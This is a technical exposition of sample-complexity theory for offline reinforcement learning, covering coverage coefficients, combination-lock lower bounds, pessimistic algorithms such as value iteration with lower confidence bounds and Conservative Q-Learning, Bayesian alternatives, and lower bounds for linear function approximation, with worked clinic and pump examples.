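The number of policies has little effect on how much data is needed. In the earlier comparison at horizon 20, evaluating one policy with $C_\pi$ = 2 took 5.4 million tuples, and searching a million policies that all have this coefficient takes 9.8 million. But if a single policy in the class has a coefficient of 200, the requirement rises to 980 million, even if that policy is terrible. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) shows how unreasonable this is with a two-action example. If the logging policy usually chooses the better action, finding a good policy should be easy, but the rarely chosen bad action determines the coefficient.

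Fitted Q-iteration needs even broader coverage. Each round produces a different function, so its analysis has to account for policies that switch from one greedy policy to another during an episode. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022) note in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* that fitted Q-iteration requires coverage of every possible policy in the MDP, while some other algorithms can work with coverage of a smaller class of policies.

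### A tree that no dataset covers

In some environments, no dataset of practical size can cover every policy. Chen and Jiang use a complete tree in which each of $A$ actions leads to a new state, for $H$ decisions. The last decision has $A^H$ state-action pairs, and for each pair, some policy reaches it with certainty. The pairs' shares of the data sum to at most 1, so at least one pair makes up no more than $1/A^H$ of the data. For a policy that always reaches that pair, the ratio of the pair's probability under the policy to its share of the data is at least $A^H$.

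With two actions and a depth of 30, this is about 1.07 billion. $C_\pi$ pools the steps, which reduces the policy's frequency at that pair to 1/30, but the coefficient is still more than 35 million.

Chen and Jiang use the tree to prove a lower bound for all algorithms. Every path ends in a reward of 1 with probability ½, except for one path where the probability is ½ + ε. The learner is given the tree and function classes that satisfy realizability and completeness, and it may choose any data distribution. For depth 30, F contains about a billion functions, one for each possible location of the better path, but the natural logarithm of its size is only about 21. Finding the better path still takes on the order of $A^H \ln(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ samples.

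Active exploration wouldn't help either. The learner already knows every transition, so it can take any path, but it can only find the best one by trying them all, and the environment is too large to cover.

### Environments that some distribution covers

Other environments with huge state spaces are much easier to cover. In a *low-rank MDP* of rank d, the transition probabilities factor as

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \psi(s') \rangle,$$

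where φ and ψ are vectors of length d. To get the distribution of the next state under a policy, we average φ over the states and actions that the policy reaches now, and take the inner product with ψ(s′). The policy therefore affects the next state's distribution only through d numbers. The state distributions of all policies lie in the same d-dimensional space, however many states there are.

Jiang and Xie use this to construct a distribution that covers every policy with a coefficient of at most A × d. They choose d policies whose state distributions span the largest possible volume in this space. The state distribution of any other policy is then a weighted sum of these d distributions. None of the weights exceeds 1 in absolute value, because otherwise swapping in the other policy would have increased the volume. A set with this property is called a barycentric spanner.

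The probability of a state under any policy is therefore at most the sum of its probabilities under the d chosen policies, which is d times its probability under an equal mixture of them. If the data collector draws states from this mixture and picks actions uniformly at random, the ratio for any state-action pair is at most A × d.

Chen and Jiang give a similar result for environments with a few hidden states and many possible observations, where each observation reveals the hidden state. For a game with 100 cells and four moves, the coefficient can be as low as 400, however many images the screen can show.

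But the collector has to know which policies to mix, and that depends on the transition probabilities. An MDP's *coverability*, a term from Xie and colleagues, is the lowest coefficient that a collector who knows the MDP could achieve. Low coverability helps a learner that can explore, but a data collector who must commit to a policy beforehand may be unable to achieve that coefficient.

### Collecting data without knowing the environment

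Most sample-complexity bounds take the coverage coefficient as given, so they don't tell a data collector how to obtain a good one. In *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021) studied the best a collector can do when it must fix its logging policy in advance. This restriction is natural in medicine or driving, where the people responsible may want to approve a policy before it is run. The collector knows nothing about the MDP except its states and actions, and the logging policy chooses each action based only on the current state.

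They proved that for an MDP with S states, A actions and horizon H, any algorithm that is guaranteed to find a policy within ε of optimal with probability 1−δ needs at least

$$\Omega\left(\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}\,\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

episodes, where Ω hides a constant factor and ε is below ½. The bound holds for every choice of logging policy, even when the transitions are deterministic.

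The proof uses a combination lock, which is a chain of H states plus a trap state with no exit. In each state of the chain, the logging policy's least likely action leads to the next state, and every other action leads to the trap. The logging policy takes the correct action with probability at most 1/A in each state, so it takes all H correct actions with probability at most $A^{-H}$ per episode.

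All rewards are zero except the reward for the correct action in the last state, which is noisy with variance 1. Its mean is 2ε in one world and −2ε in the other. A policy that is less than ε short of optimal in the first world must enter the combination more than half the time, which makes it more than ε short of optimal in the second. The learner therefore has to tell the two worlds apart, and only episodes with the full combination help it do so.

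A standard measure of how different two distributions are, the relative entropy, is 8ε² for a single draw of this reward. For m episodes it is at most $8m\epsilon^2/A^H$. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, the learner's probability of failure in at least one of the worlds is then at least $\frac{1}{4}\exp(-8m\epsilon^2/A^H)$. This is δ or more whenever

$$m \le \frac{A^H \ln(1/4\delta)}{8\epsilon^2}.$$

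If there are too few states for a chain of length H, the same argument works with one of length S−1. For two actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the numbers are as follows.

| States | Decisions per episode | Episodes that are not enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 80 |
| 11 | 20 | 21,000 |
| 21 | 20 | 21 million |
| 31 | 30 | 22 billion |

The bound is small for a clinic with three states, even with twenty visits per patient. It becomes prohibitively large only if the number of states and the horizon are both large.

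Choosing actions uniformly at random minimizes the bound. For any other logging policy, each factor of A is replaced by one over the probability of the least likely action. If doctors choose the more common of two drugs 90% of the time in every state, the factor is 10 instead of 2, and over twenty decisions the product of these factors rises from $2^{20}$, about a million, to $10^{20}$.

Starting from a good logging policy doesn't help either. The reward in the lock is worth 2ε, so a policy that never earns it is already within 2ε of optimal, yet halving that gap takes just as many episodes. If the goal is to maximize long-run average reward, no finite number of episodes is enough. The best reward may be reachable only through a transition that is arbitrarily rare in the data, but that the right policy eventually makes if it runs long enough.

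Xiao and colleagues extend the bound to linear function approximation, with the number of features in place of S. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) proves an exponential lower bound for discounted problems with linear function classes, even with the best data distribution anyone could choose in advance. That result depends on the function class, because when there are few enough states to list in a table, learning is easy if state-action pairs can be chosen freely.

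Uniform logging is nearly sufficient if transitions are deterministic. Each reachable state-action pair can then be reached in at most S steps without repeating a state, and a uniformly random policy follows that route with probability at least $A^{-S}$. Xiao and colleagues claim a similar upper bound for random transitions, but their proof wrongly treats choosing a random action at every visit as equivalent to picking one deterministic policy at random and keeping it. Suppose there are two states, and one of two actions stays in the first state while the other leaves it for good. The uniform policy is still staying at the third decision with probability 1/8, while a policy that always stays does so with probability 1. The ratio is eight, which exceeds the proof's limit of four. The lower bound doesn't depend on the flawed step.

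### Good coverage that a fixed policy cannot reach

The lock with 21 states and two actions has only 42 state-action pairs. If a dataset contained each pair equally often, the ratio would be at most 42 for every policy at every step. With a simulator that can start in any state, we could generate such a dataset directly, and the number of samples needed would grow only polynomially with the horizon and the number of states and actions.

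A hospital can't start a patient in an arbitrary state, so its records come as trajectories. In the combination lock, when the logging policy picks actions uniformly at random, only about one trajectory in a million contains the last state-action pair. A distribution that covers everything exists, but a policy chosen in advance doesn't produce it, because the collector would need to know the combination to choose the right actions.

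A collector that may change the policy between episodes can learn the right action from each wrong one. It needs at most 20 failed episodes to find the combination, and about 70 more to determine with 95% confidence whether the reward is positive. The total is about 90 episodes, compared with more than 21 million.

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) turns this idea into a general procedure for MDPs with few enough states to list. For each state and step, an online learner is rewarded only for reaching that state at that step, which yields policies that get there as often as possible. The collector then runs a random mixture of these policies, choosing actions uniformly at random in the target state, and records the trajectories. This dataset is good enough to optimize any reward function specified later. The offline learner receives a fixed dataset, but collecting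 it requires a great deal of exploration.

### Records of varied human decisions

A hospital's records come from many doctors who have different habits, remember their patients' histories, and know some medicine. One might object that a theorem about a single blind policy has little relevance to such records.

The theorem still applies when the data comes from many doctors who follow different rules. Suppose a randomly chosen doctor treats each patient, and each doctor follows a fixed rule that may depend on the patient's whole history. Each of the $A^H$ possible combinations then has some probability of appearing in a record. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one combination has a probability of at most $1/A^H$. The proof then works for a lock with that combination.

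The theorem concerns the worst MDP for a logging policy fixed in advance, whereas doctors choose treatments using what they know about the real MDP. If pharmacology or earlier trials would suggest the best sequence of treatments, that sequence may be common in the records, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. It also doesn't apply to doctors who change their practice as results come in, since they are exploring actively, if slowly. In both cases, some of the knowledge came from trying the alternatives on earlier patients.

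The lock is also an extreme environment, because one wrong action rules out any reward. But if patients can recover from a poor choice, random decisions may reach every important state quickly, as they do in the one-state loop.

But knowledge also makes records narrower. Doctors who agree on a treatment rarely try anything else, so their records may cover good policies well but hardly cover most others. Xiao and colleagues call it unrealistic that promising results in offline reinforcement learning almost always use datasets from a noisy version of a near-optimal policy. This is a fair complaint for an unfamiliar environment. The records of competent professionals may be closer to those datasets than to the lock, but that has to be established for each set of records. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) attributes an offline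 learner's success in finding a near-optimal policy to luck, because the data happened to cover what that policy does.

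## Covering one good policy, and learning by pessimism

Records of competent decisions tend to cover a few good policies and little else, so they usually lack all-policy coverage. A learner can still do well with such records if it accounts for its uncertainty about other policies. The simplest example is a two-armed bandit, a problem with one state and one decision between two actions. The actions are called arms, and each use of an arm is called a pull.

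Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The data contain 10,000 pulls of arm A, with an average reward of 0.70, and two pulls of arm B, which both paid 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true mean of an arm with n pulls is within $u = \sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of its observed average with probability at least 1−δ. For δ = 5%, this gives the following bounds.

| Arm | Pulls | Average | u | Lower bound |
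|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 0.70 | 0.014 | 0.69 |
| B | 2 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

A learner that relies on the averages picks B. *Pessimism* means judging each policy by the lowest value consistent with the data and choosing the one that scores highest, which here is A.

### Why only the comparator's uncertainty counts

Write $\hat r(a)$ for the average reward of arm a and r(a) for its true mean, and suppose every true mean lies within u(a) of its average. If $\hat a$ is the arm with the highest lower bound, then for any other arm a,

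$$r(\hat a) \ge \hat r(\hat a) - u(\hat a) \ge \hat r(a) - u(a) \ge r(a) - 2u(a).$$

The outer steps use the confidence intervals, and the middle step holds because $\hat a$ has the highest lower bound. So the loss against arm a is at most 2u(a), which doesn't depend on the uncertainty about the chosen arm. Against A, the loss is at most 0.027. Adding a hundred barely tested arms would raise this bound only slightly, since all the intervals would need to be a little wider to hold at once.

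A learner that picks the highest average can only bound its loss by u(a) + u($\hat a$). In the example this is 0.97, almost the whole range of rewards. The extra term comes from what Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call spurious correlation, the earlier problem that choosing the highest estimate favours overestimated actions. If B's true mean were 0.3, both pulls of B would still return 1 in 9% of datasets, and the learner would then lose 0.4. More pulls of A wouldn't help. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, prove that for every dataset size of at least 500, there is a two-armed problem in which picking the highest average loses at least 0.29 in expectation. In these problems, the expected loss of pessimism shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the dataset size.

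Now suppose B's true mean is 0.95. A pessimistic learner still picks A and loses 0.25 on every future decision. The guarantee still holds, because it allows a loss of up to 2u(B), which is 1.92, and no loss can exceed 1. About 27 pulls averaging 0.95 would have lifted B's lower bound above A's, but an offline learner can't collect the 25 more pulls it needs.

### Lower confidence bounds in a table

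In an MDP, the corresponding condition on the data is *single-policy coverage*, which means that the concentrability coefficient $C_\pi$ is bounded for one comparator policy. We write C* for the coefficient of the optimal policy. In a bandit, C* is one divided by the best arm's share of the data. In the example, C* is about 1 if A is the best arm and 5,001 if B is.

Rashidinejad and colleagues extend the bandit rule to MDPs with few enough states to list. Their algorithm, value iteration with lower confidence bounds, estimates the reward and transition probabilities of each state-action pair from the tuples for that pair. It starts with all values at zero and repeats the Bellman update with a penalty:

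$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \hat r(s,a) - V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{L}{n(s,a)}} + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

Here n(s,a) is the number of tuples for the pair (s,a), or 1 if there are none, and L is a constant times a logarithmic factor. If the highest Q(s,a) over a state's actions exceeds the state's old value, it becomes the new value, and the policy switches to the action that attains it. Otherwise the state keeps its old value and action. The algorithm returns its current policy after about ln(N)/(1−γ) rounds, where N is the total number of tuples.

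In the clinic example, only three of the 400 tuples came from worse patients who received the standard drug. If those three averaged 0.6 by luck and the 57 tuples for the strong drug averaged 0.5, the simple Hoeffding widths from the bandit give lower bounds of −0.18 for the standard drug and 0.32 for the strong one, so the learner correctly gives the strong drug. It then uses 0.32 instead of 0.5 as the value of a worse patient when it compares drugs for the first visit. Uncertainty about later decisions therefore lowers the estimated value of earlier ones.

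### A penalty at every state and action

Jin and colleagues show that the argument works for any estimate of the Bellman update whose error the learner can bound. Their pessimistic value iteration works backward from the last decision. At each step $h$, it estimates the Bellman update of the value function computed for step $h+1$. It then subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$, restricts the result to the range of possible returns, and takes the greedy action. The penalty must, with high probability, be at least as large as the estimate's error at every state-action pair.

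The proof uses the earlier bound on the loss of a greedy policy, which was proportional to the average of $f - \mathcal{T}f$ under the learned policy minus its average under the optimal policy. Subtracting the penalty makes $f - \mathcal{T}f$ zero or negative everywhere, so the learned policy's average can no longer add to the loss. The difference also never falls below $-2\Gamma_h$. This leaves

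$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \le 2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big],$$

which depends only on how uncertain the estimates are along the optimal policy's path.

Their main application is the linear MDP, a low-rank MDP whose d features φ(s,a) are known and whose expected rewards are also linear in them. The penalty is then

$$\Gamma_h(s,a) = \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top \Lambda_h^{-1} \phi(s,a)},$$

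where $\Lambda_h$ is the sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the records of step h, plus the identity matrix, and β is of the order of dH, up to logarithms. If K recorded episodes cover the feature directions that the optimal policy uses, the loss is at most of the order of $d^{3/2}H^2/\sqrt{K}$, again up to logarithms. Jin and colleagues also prove a lower bound for all algorithms that matches their guarantee except for the factor β.

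The guarantee holds however the data collector chooses actions, so it applies to doctors who change their practice as results come in. But rewards and next states must depend only on the recorded state and action. This condition can fail if doctors respond to something the records omit, such as how ill a patient looks.

The penalty accounts only for noise in the linear fit. In the earlier dosing example, the doctors had given only 20 mg and 40 mg. Suppose the fitted line rises by 0.05 between 40 mg and 50 mg, and β is 2. With 1,000 records, the penalty at 50 mg exceeds the penalty at 40 mg by 0.052, so a learner choosing between these doses chooses 40 mg. With 4,000 records, the difference is 0.026, so the learner prescribes 50 mg. The extra records contain no evidence about doses above 40 mg, so this kind of pessimism gives no protection if the response stops being linear there.

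### Pessimism over whole value functions

Even if F is Bellman complete, subtracting a penalty from the update of a function in F usually gives a function outside F, so the next regression may have no good fit. Linear MDPs avoid this problem because the Bellman update of any function, even one outside F, is linear in the features.

In *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021) estimate the mean squared Bellman error of every function in F for each policy π in the class Π, using the noise correction of Antos and colleagues. Without modifying the functions, they keep those whose estimated error is below a threshold of order $V_{\max}^2\ln(|F||\Pi|/\delta)/n$, where n is the number of tuples. These functions form the *version space* of π. The learner finds the lowest value that any of them implies for π at the starting state, and chooses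 the policy for which this value is highest.

The threshold is large enough that, with high probability, every version space contains the true value function of its policy. The lowest value is then never above J(π), and the bandit argument applies again, so the loss against π is at most J(π) minus π's own lowest value. The function that attains this lowest value has a small Bellman error on the data. By the telescoping lemma and the coverage measure $C_\pi^{\mathrm{sq}}$ from earlier, its value for π cannot be far from J(π). With probability at least 1−δ, for any π in Π,

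$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi^{\mathrm{sq}}\,\ln(|F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

In the earlier search over a million policies, one badly covered policy multiplied the required number of tuples by a hundred. With version-space pessimism, the original 9.8 million tuples are enough, ignoring constants, to compete with a comparator policy whose coefficient is 2, no matter how large the other policies' coefficients are.

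The method requires F to contain the value function of every policy in Π and to be complete for each policy's update $\mathcal{T}^\pi$. This requirement is stronger than completeness for $\mathcal{T}$, and learning under partial coverage can fail without it.

Suppose 1% of a comparator's decisions fall on state-action pairs that never appear in the data. Its density ratio is then infinite, but Xie and colleagues prove a version of the bound that splits the comparator's occupancy into a covered and an uncovered part. The loss from the uncovered part is small if the functions in the version space nearly agree there, and grows as they disagree more. The bound holds for any split, including the best one, and the algorithm doesn't need to know which split that is. By contrast, the method in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* ignores pairs that are too rare in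 the data, which requires choosing a cut-off in advance.

Searching over every policy is rarely feasible, so a practical variant alternates between two steps. It finds a function with a low starting value and a small Bellman error for the current policy, then shifts the policy toward actions to which that function assigns high values. Its guarantee is weaker, since halving the error bound takes about 32 times as much data in general and 8 times as much for linear classes, compared with four times as much for the exhaustive search.

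### How many records a table needs

The number of tuples needed in the tabular case follows from averaging the penalty over the optimal policy's occupancy $d^\star$. The count n(s,a) is about $N d^D(s,a)$, and $d^D$ is at least $d^\star/C^\star$ by the definition of C*. Since the optimal policy uses only one action in each of the S states,

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\star}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{N d^D}}\right] \le \sqrt{\frac{C^\star}{N}}\sum_{s}\sqrt{d^\star(s)} \le \sqrt{\frac{S C^\star}{N}}.$$

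The number of actions therefore matters only through logarithms. Each penalty carries a factor $V_{\max}$ = 1/(1−γ), and adding penalties over an episode brings in another. The analysis by Rashidinejad and colleagues also splits the data into about 1/(1−γ) batches and uses a fresh one in each round, so that each estimate is independent of the values it multiplies. Up to logarithms, they need

$$N \approx \frac{S C^\star}{(1-\gamma)^5 \epsilon^2}$$

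tuples for an expected loss of ε, which is measured here in units of reward.

Their lower bound for all algorithms has $(1-\gamma)^3$ in place of $(1-\gamma)^5$ when C* is well above 1. Li and colleagues closed this gap in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* by proving that $SC^\star/((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2)$ tuples suffice, up to logarithmic factors. They reuse the whole dataset in every round, which removes one factor of the horizon. They remove the other by basing the penalty on the estimated variance of the next state's value. Over an episode, these variances add up to no more than the variance of the return, whereas the cruder penalty assumes the largest possible variance at every step.

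For 100 states, C* = 2, γ = 0.95 and a loss of 5% of the maximum return, the formulas give 640 million tuples for the older analysis and 1.6 million for the newer one, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### From imitation to offline learning

If C* is exactly 1, the data come from the optimal policy, and a learner can simply copy what it sees without using rewards. Rashidinejad and colleagues study what happens as the data move away from this case. Their clearest result is for contextual bandits, which have one decision per episode but several states, such as a clinic that sees each patient once. With at least two states, the expected loss of pessimism is of the order of

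$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^\star-1)}{N}} + \frac{S}{N}$$

up to logarithms, and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. The S/N term comes from states in which the best action never appears in the data. For 100 states and 100,000 tuples, the formula gives these values.

| C* | Order of the loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 1.01 | 0.004 |
| 1.1 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.096 |

Halving the loss takes twice as much data at C* = 1 and about four times as much at C* = 2. The learner doesn't need to know C* to get these rates.

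Copying the most common action in each state is much less robust. With C* = 1.1, about 9% of the data can consist of wrong actions. If these all occur in records of one type of patient, who makes up just under 10% of the population, the wrong action can be the more common one for those patients. A learner that copies will then choose the wrong action for them, however many records it has. A pessimistic learner compares the rewards of the two actions and finds the better one once it has enough records.

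With a single state, copying does better than pessimism when the best arm makes up more than half the data. The expected loss of copying then falls exponentially with N. Pessimism becomes copying when its penalty is very large, and picks the arm with the highest average reward when the penalty is very small. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no setting of the penalty achieves the best rate both when the best arm makes up more than half the data and when it is rare.

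For MDPs, they prove a loss of order 1/N only when C* is within roughly 1/N of 1. They conjecture that above that range the loss changes smoothly with C* − 1, as it does for contextual bandits, and confirm this in an example with three decisions. A general proof is harder because the choice of action also depends on estimated values of later states.

### As good as the best covered policy

If $\epsilon_\pi$ is the error bound for a comparator π, these guarantees amount to

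$$J(\hat\pi) \ge \max_{\pi \in \Pi}\,\big[J(\pi) - \epsilon_\pi\big].$$

The learned policy is nearly as good as the best policy that the data cover, but that policy may itself be poor. In the clinic, the value that the learned policy approaches as records accumulate depends on what the doctors tried.

| Drugs in the records | Best covered policy | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Standard only | Always standard | 0.68 |
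| Standard at the first visit, both at the second | Standard first, then the better drug for each state | 0.80 |
| Both at both visits | The optimal policy | 0.90 |

A million more patients on the standard drug would make the 0.68 more certain but not higher. The logging policy is always covered because its own coefficient is 1, so the learned policy should not be much worse than the doctors.

### A policy that also has to recover

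The coefficient C* weights states by how often the comparator visits them. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (Zurek, Zamir and Chen, 2025) shows that this weighting can leave out essential data when a process never ends and the goal is the long-run average reward.

A hypothetical pump, modelled on their two-state example, earns 1 per decision while running and 0 while stalled. It has two control settings, X and Y. X never changes the state. Y stalls a running pump with probability one in a million and restarts a stalled one with probability 1/100. The best policy uses X while running and Y while stalled, so in the long run the pump is never stalled. If the data contain a million uses of each setting while running and 100 of each while stalled, there is about a 13% chance that no recorded decision changed the state, in which case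 X and Y look identical. A learner that happens to choose Y while running and X while stalled will eventually stall the pump for good, so its average reward is 0.

Choosing Y in both states would lower the reward by only about 0.0001 per decision. The danger is not knowing how to recover from a stall, which can't be learned from more data on the running pump. In a 20-decision episode that starts with the pump running, the chance of a stall is at most 20 in a million, so the missing records would hardly matter. But a controller that makes ten decisions per second makes a million in about 28 hours, so they could matter in continuous operation.

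Zurek and colleagues prove that a bounded amount of extra data solves the problem. They define a policy's *hitting radius* as the expected time it needs to reach a suitably chosen central state from the worst starting state, which is 100 decisions for the best pump policy. The data must contain the comparator's action in every state, including states it never visits in the long run. The required number of samples is of the order of the hitting radius squared, up to logarithmic factors, and does not grow with the rest of the dataset. They also prove that a number proportional to the hitting radius can be too small. With enough of this data, the loss in average reward is of the order of $\sqrt{S h/m}$, where h is the most that the starting state can change total reward and m measures the amount of data on the comparator's long-run states. For the pump, with m equal to a million, this is about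 0.014.

Earlier bounds for average reward did not require these extra records. They depended on quantities such as the slowest mixing time of any policy, which makes them vacuous here because one policy stays stalled almost forever. Avoiding that dependence is an improvement, but the new condition may be hard to meet. A well-run plant has few records of stalls, and the theorem requires records of the right response to each kind of stall. The theorem also assumes that the rewards are known and that there are few enough states to list.

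### Conservative Q-Learning and behaviour regularization

Valid confidence bounds are hard to compute for neural networks, so practical algorithms use substitutes. Conservative Q-Learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a term to the usual regression loss. The term is α times the difference between the average Q-value under some comparison distribution μ over actions and the average Q-value of the recorded actions. It pushes down the values of actions that are rare in the data and pushes up those of common ones. With one decision, a table of values and half the mean squared error as the regression loss, the minimum is at

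$$Q(a) = \hat r(a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a)}{\pi_D(a)} - 1\right).$$

In the two-armed example with a uniform μ, the penalty on B is about 2,500α, and any α above 0.00012 makes the learner prefer A, as pessimism does. But the penalty depends on each arm's share of the data, not on the number of pulls. If each arm had 10,000 times as many pulls, and the 20,000 pulls of B averaged 0.95, the lower confidence bound for B would be 0.94 and pessimism would choose B. With α = 0.001, the value of B would be 0.95 − 2.5 = −1.55, and the learner would still pick A. For the penalty to behave like a confidence bound, α has to shrink as the data grows. Common versions let μ favour actions with high estimated values, which complicates the formula but still leaves α to be chosen. Xie and colleagues describe the theory behind this approach as sound for tables but only a heuristic for general function classes.

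Conservative Q-Learning's results on standard benchmarks are roughly what single-policy coverage would suggest. In D4RL, a collection of simulated robot-control datasets, a score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. In scores collected by Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, the algorithm reaches between 95 and 109 on three datasets that include expert behaviour, but 31, 5 and 5 on three datasets from random policies.

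Behaviour regularization instead keeps the learned policy close to the logging policy. One common form subtracts λ times the relative entropy between the two policies from the estimated reward. For a single decision, the resulting policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $\pi_D(a)\,e^{\hat r(a)/\lambda}$. People also use such penalties to tune language models.

Suppose 90,000 pulls of one arm averaged 0.70 and 10,000 pulls of another averaged 0.90. Pessimism always chooses the second arm, because that arm's lower bound is 0.89, which is still above 0.70. With λ = 0.1, the regularized policy chooses the second arm only 45% of the time and earns 0.79. More data in the same proportions would not change this. Jin and colleagues emphasize that their guarantee for pessimism puts no limit on how far the learned policy may depart from the logging policy. Regularization is easier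 to use with a neural network whose errors nobody can bound, because it needs no estimate of uncertainty.

### Averaging over possible worlds

Pessimism ranks policies by their lowest value over the models consistent with the data. A Bayesian learner ranks them by their average value under a posterior distribution, which weights models by how plausible they are given the data and a prior:

$$\text{pessimism: } \max_\pi \min_{m} J(\pi,m), \qquad \text{Bayesian: } \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{m}\big[J(\pi,m)\big].$$

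In the two-armed example, a uniform prior over means between 0 and 1 gives B an expected mean of 0.75 after its two successes. For a single decision, the Bayesian learner therefore chooses B over A, although there is a 34% chance that B's true mean is below 0.70. With a Beta(2,2) prior, which is moderately concentrated around one half, B's expected mean is 0.67 and the learner chooses A. If B's true mean is 0.95, the uniform prior avoids the loss that pessimism incurs, but after only two pulls, the choice still depends on the prior.

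The case for averaging is stronger when the learner can adapt after deployment. Ni and colleagues test this on a two-armed bandit with 100 decisions per episode. The dataset contains only one arm, which has a mean reward of 0.5. They train many reward models on this data, and the models agree about the recorded arm but disagree widely about the other. An agent that maximizes its average return over these models tries the unseen arm briefly, then settles on whichever arm looks better. It does slightly worse than a pessimistic agent if the unseen arm is bad and much better if it is good. The pessimistic agent never tries the unseen arm if its penalty is large enough.

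Ni and colleagues also compare the worst-case and Bayesian principles theoretically, using a separate coverage ratio for each policy. The worst-case ratio can grow without limit on skewed data, while averaging over the posterior keeps the Bayesian ratio bounded. But this advantage depends on the posterior giving reasonable weight to the true environment.

For robot control, Ni and colleagues approximate the posterior with 100 neural network models and train a policy with memory on simulated episodes, each using one model throughout. Without penalties, such methods tend to overestimate values. To reduce this, the researchers simulate hundreds of steps, so that the return depends more on predicted rewards and less on the estimated value of the last state. With γ = 0.99, that estimate's weight is 0.95 after 5 steps but less than 0.01 after 500. The researchers stop a simulation when the models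 disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset, so the method is still somewhat cautious about unfamiliar states.

On twelve D4RL locomotion datasets, the method averages 80.1, compared with 83.6 for the best conservative method and 61.6 for Conservative Q-Learning. On maze navigation, it averages 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best conservative method that also learns a model. It ranks among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets, but on only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage and medium quality. Adding a small penalty barely changes the locomotion average, though on one dataset a penalty raises the score from 54 to 106.

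The experiments understate how hard it is to use either approach with only a fixed dataset. Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by running the trained policies in the true environment, which for a hospital would mean trying each candidate policy on patients. They describe this way of choosing settings as common practice, including for the conservative methods in their comparison.

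## Why covering the features is not enough

When the state space is large, most of the state-action pairs that a policy visits never appear in the records. $C_\pi$ is then infinite, and the learner has to generalize through features. This worked in the dosing example, where records of 20 mg and 40 mg were enough to evaluate a dose of 30 mg. But that example had only one state, and its function class was Bellman complete, which is hard to verify in larger problems. Realizability and feature coverage are not enough when there is more than one decision, although they are enough in ordinary regression.

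### Two states and unlimited data

*A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting* (Amortila, Jiang and Xie, 2020) gives an example with two states and one action in each. State 1 leads to state 2 with reward 0. State 2 leads back to itself with an unknown reward r at every step, so its value is r/(1−γ) and the value of state 1 is γr/(1−γ). The single feature φ equals γ in state 1 and 1 in state 2. Setting θ = r/(1−γ) makes θφ the true value function, so realizability holds for every r.

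The data contain only state 1. The feature covariance matrix is the single number γ², which is 0.90 for γ = 0.95. The largest possible value is 1, so feature coverage is good. But the Bellman equation for θφ in state 1 is

$$\gamma\theta = 0 + \gamma \cdot \theta,$$

which holds for every θ. A million more records would give the same equation a million more times. If r lies between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, the value of state 1 could be anywhere from 0 to 19, and any estimate is wrong by at least 9.5 in one of the two extreme cases.

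Dividing the value of state 1 by γ would give θ, but the records don't contain that value. They contain only a reward and a next state, whose value depends on the same unknown θ. Estimating a value from estimates of later values is called *bootstrapping*, and here it yields no information about θ.

Bellman completeness would rule this example out. The update of θφ is γθ in state 1 and r + γθ in state 2. Every function in the class is γ times as large in state 1 as in state 2, so the update is in the class only if θ = r + γθ. Only the correct θ satisfies this equation.

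Amortila and his co-authors extend the example to d features by using d copies of it, and to choosing a policy by giving state 1 a second action. This action leads to a third state with its own unknown reward and its own feature. The two actions can then independently have any value between 0 and 19, and the data don't show which is better.

Least-squares temporal difference learning, a classical method that solves the average Bellman equation on the data, reduces to 0 × θ = 0 in the two-state example. *A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation* (2022) proves that when this method cannot solve a problem, neither can a broad class of other linear estimators, even with infinite data.

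### A small signal at the last step

The two-state example works only if the process never ends. If there is a last step, its expected rewards are its values, so the learner can find that step's parameters by regression and then work backward one step at a time. With d features, H decisions and no noise, dH well-chosen observations are enough (200 for 10 features and 20 decisions).

Real records are noisy, and Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove that noise can raise this number enormously. Their assumptions are generous to the learner:

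- At each step, the value function $Q^\pi$ of every policy π is linear in d known features, not just that of the policy to be evaluated.
- Every feature vector has length at most 1, and at each step the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix is 1/d. This is the best possible, because the d eigenvalues add up to at most 1.
- The data for each step are independent tuples from a fixed distribution.

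Even so, for every algorithm there is an MDP in which estimating the value of any policy to within a constant error, with probability 0.9, takes at least

$$\Omega\big((d/2)^H\big)$$

samples. For 10 features and 20 decisions, this is about $10^{14}$.

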